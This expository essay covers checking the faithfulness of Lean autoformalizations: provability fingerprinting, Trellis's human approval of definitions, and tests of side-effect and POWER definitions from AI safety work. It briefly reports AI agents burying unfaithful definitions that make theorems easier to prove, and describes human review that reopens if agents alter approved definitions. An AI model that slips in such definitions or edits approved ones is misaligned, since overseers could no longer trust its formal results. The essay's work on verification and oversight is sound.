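Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting (Mohammad and Sheikh 2026, *The Faithfulness Gap*) checks a Lean translation without a trusted formal version. A language model reads the original sentence and writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from it. A proving program then tries for up to 30 seconds to determine whether each probe follows from the Lean translation. To get sharper probes, another program alters the original sentence, for example by dropping a condition, and the model looks for statements that follow from only one of the two versions.

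In one case the original sentence was "A function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous on that interval", and the translation left out "closed". The probe exposed the omission with the function 1/x between 0 and 1, which is continuous there but not uniformly continuous because its values grow without limit near 0.

On 2,183 translations, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. A language model asked to directly judge the translations detected 63.3% of the unfaithful ones with the same false alarm rate. When Mohammad and Sheikh used the method to choose among four translations and request repairs, the share of unfaithful results fell from 19.4% to 10.3%.

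Their theory has the weakness that Li and colleagues describe, because it treats a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to one that mathematicians would accept. One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. A bad translation says that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. The correct version is also a theorem, so the two are provably equivalent, and the bad one counts as faithful. With a perfect prover, the method could only separate true translations from false ones. The reported results may partly depend on the real prover being too weak to prove one statement without using the other.

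Mohammad and Sheikh say the method can't detect "convention drift", in which a translation follows a different convention but has the same consequences. Their example concerns groups, algebraic structures in which every element has an inverse. The original sentence was about structure-preserving maps between groups, and stated that a map that sends only the identity to the identity never sends two different elements to the same element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements needn't have inverses, and it passed the method's check.

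But the claim is false for monoids, so this change isn't just a matter of convention. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form a monoid under addition, and 0 and 1 form another if we combine them by taking the larger. The map that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1 is a homomorphism between them. Only 0 goes to 0, but 1 and 2 both go to 1. The method had approved a false statement, and its designers mistook the error for a harmless difference. They recommend using the method to decide which translations experts should review first, and this example supports that advice.

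### Approving definitions before the proofs

Trellis, a system for translating whole papers into Lean, has people check the definitions before AI agents start on the proofs. Pegden (2026) explains in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* that this design came from his early experiments, in which even strong agents often wrote one unfaithful definition deep inside a project that changed the meaning of every theorem they were trying to prove.

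His main demonstration of how this could happen uses the Ramsey number r(s, k), the smallest n such that every graph with n points has either s points all joined to one another or k points with no lines between them. The mathematician Domagoj Bradač had just proved new lower bounds on these numbers. If a buried definition made Ramsey numbers larger than they are, lower bounds would become easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proofs.

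In Trellis, agents first write each definition and theorem in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean, and other agents check that the two versions match. A program then finds the definitions that affect the meaning of the paper's main theorems and shows them to a person. The agents begin the formal proofs only after the person approves these definitions. The program reopens the human review if a later edit changes an approved definition, even by turning a 3 into a 4, but not if the edit only rewrites a proof.

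In the run on Bradač's paper, the finished project had 156 parts, but the statements of the five main theorems depended on only four of its definitions. A reader could therefore check what the results mean by reading nine short pieces of Lean, the five statements and the four definitions. GPT-5.5 did all the agents' work in about two days, using 35% of a ChatGPT Pro subscription's weekly allowance.

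The procedure protects against agents that change a definition after approval, but not against a reviewer who approves a wrong one. It also treats the definitions in Lean's library as fixed, so the reviewer has to know, for example, how Lean divides natural numbers. It starts from a paper in which mathematicians have already settled what the terms mean. Lakatos would have objected to fixing concepts before the proofs, since he thought proofs improved concepts. Trellis allows such improvements, as long as a person looks at them.

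### Trying the checks on side effects and power

The automatic checks are the hardest to apply to alignment concepts. Nobody has a trusted formal definition of a side effect or corrigibility, so SemantEq would have nothing to compare a new definition with. A system like Trellis could stop agents from altering an approved definition, but the person approving it couldn't check it against a textbook, as someone reviewing a definition of Ramsey numbers can.

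The squeezing argument would need one condition that every side effect meets and another that only side effects meet. A natural choice for the first is that the agent leaves the world different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The driving agent is a counterexample, because the coffee it spills is a side effect even though a crash would have spilled it if the agent had done nothing.

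Suppose a sufficient condition for a harmful side effect is that the agent permanently rules out some state of the world that it could have kept possible without doing its task any worse. A robot clearing a building site could meet this condition by safely destroying an old bomb that it could have driven around. This rules out every state in which the bomb explodes, but nobody would call it a harmful side effect. Relative reachability, in its basic form, would still penalize the robot.

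Even if people accepted both conditions, the bounds would be far apart, because a robot that moves a chair changes the world but can put the chair back. The squeeze therefore fails at every step. Its failures show that a definition of side effects must specify what the agent should have been doing instead and which lost possibilities people would miss.

Comparing a definition's results with people's judgments in clear cases is much easier, and it works for any definition that gives numbers. POWER, for example, can be calculated with a random reward between 0 and 1 for each state in which a robot can settle. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). The table compares pairs of robots for which most people would say that robot A has more power.

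| Robot A | Robot B | POWER of A | POWER of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can settle in any of three rooms | Is stuck in its dock | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Can leave a town's water supply on or off | Can show any of four coloured lights | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Can settle in any of three control rooms of a power station | Can settle in any of three empty rooms | 3/4 | 3/4 |

POWER agrees with ordinary judgment only in the first row. Turner could reply that the models for the other two rows are too small. Turning off the water or entering a control room leads to many further states, such as townspeople paying to have the water back, and a model that included them would give robot A more options. This is a fair reply, but the verdict then depends on which consequences the modeller includes, which the theorems don't determine. The test is most useful if someone other than the definition's author chooses the cases before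 anyone calculates the numbers.

Shannon's practice carries over easily. Holtman already avoids the word "corrigible" in technical papers. Turner and colleagues wrote POWER in capitals to mark it as a defined quantity, but titled their paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A title about keeping long-run options open would have been duller but closer to what they proved.
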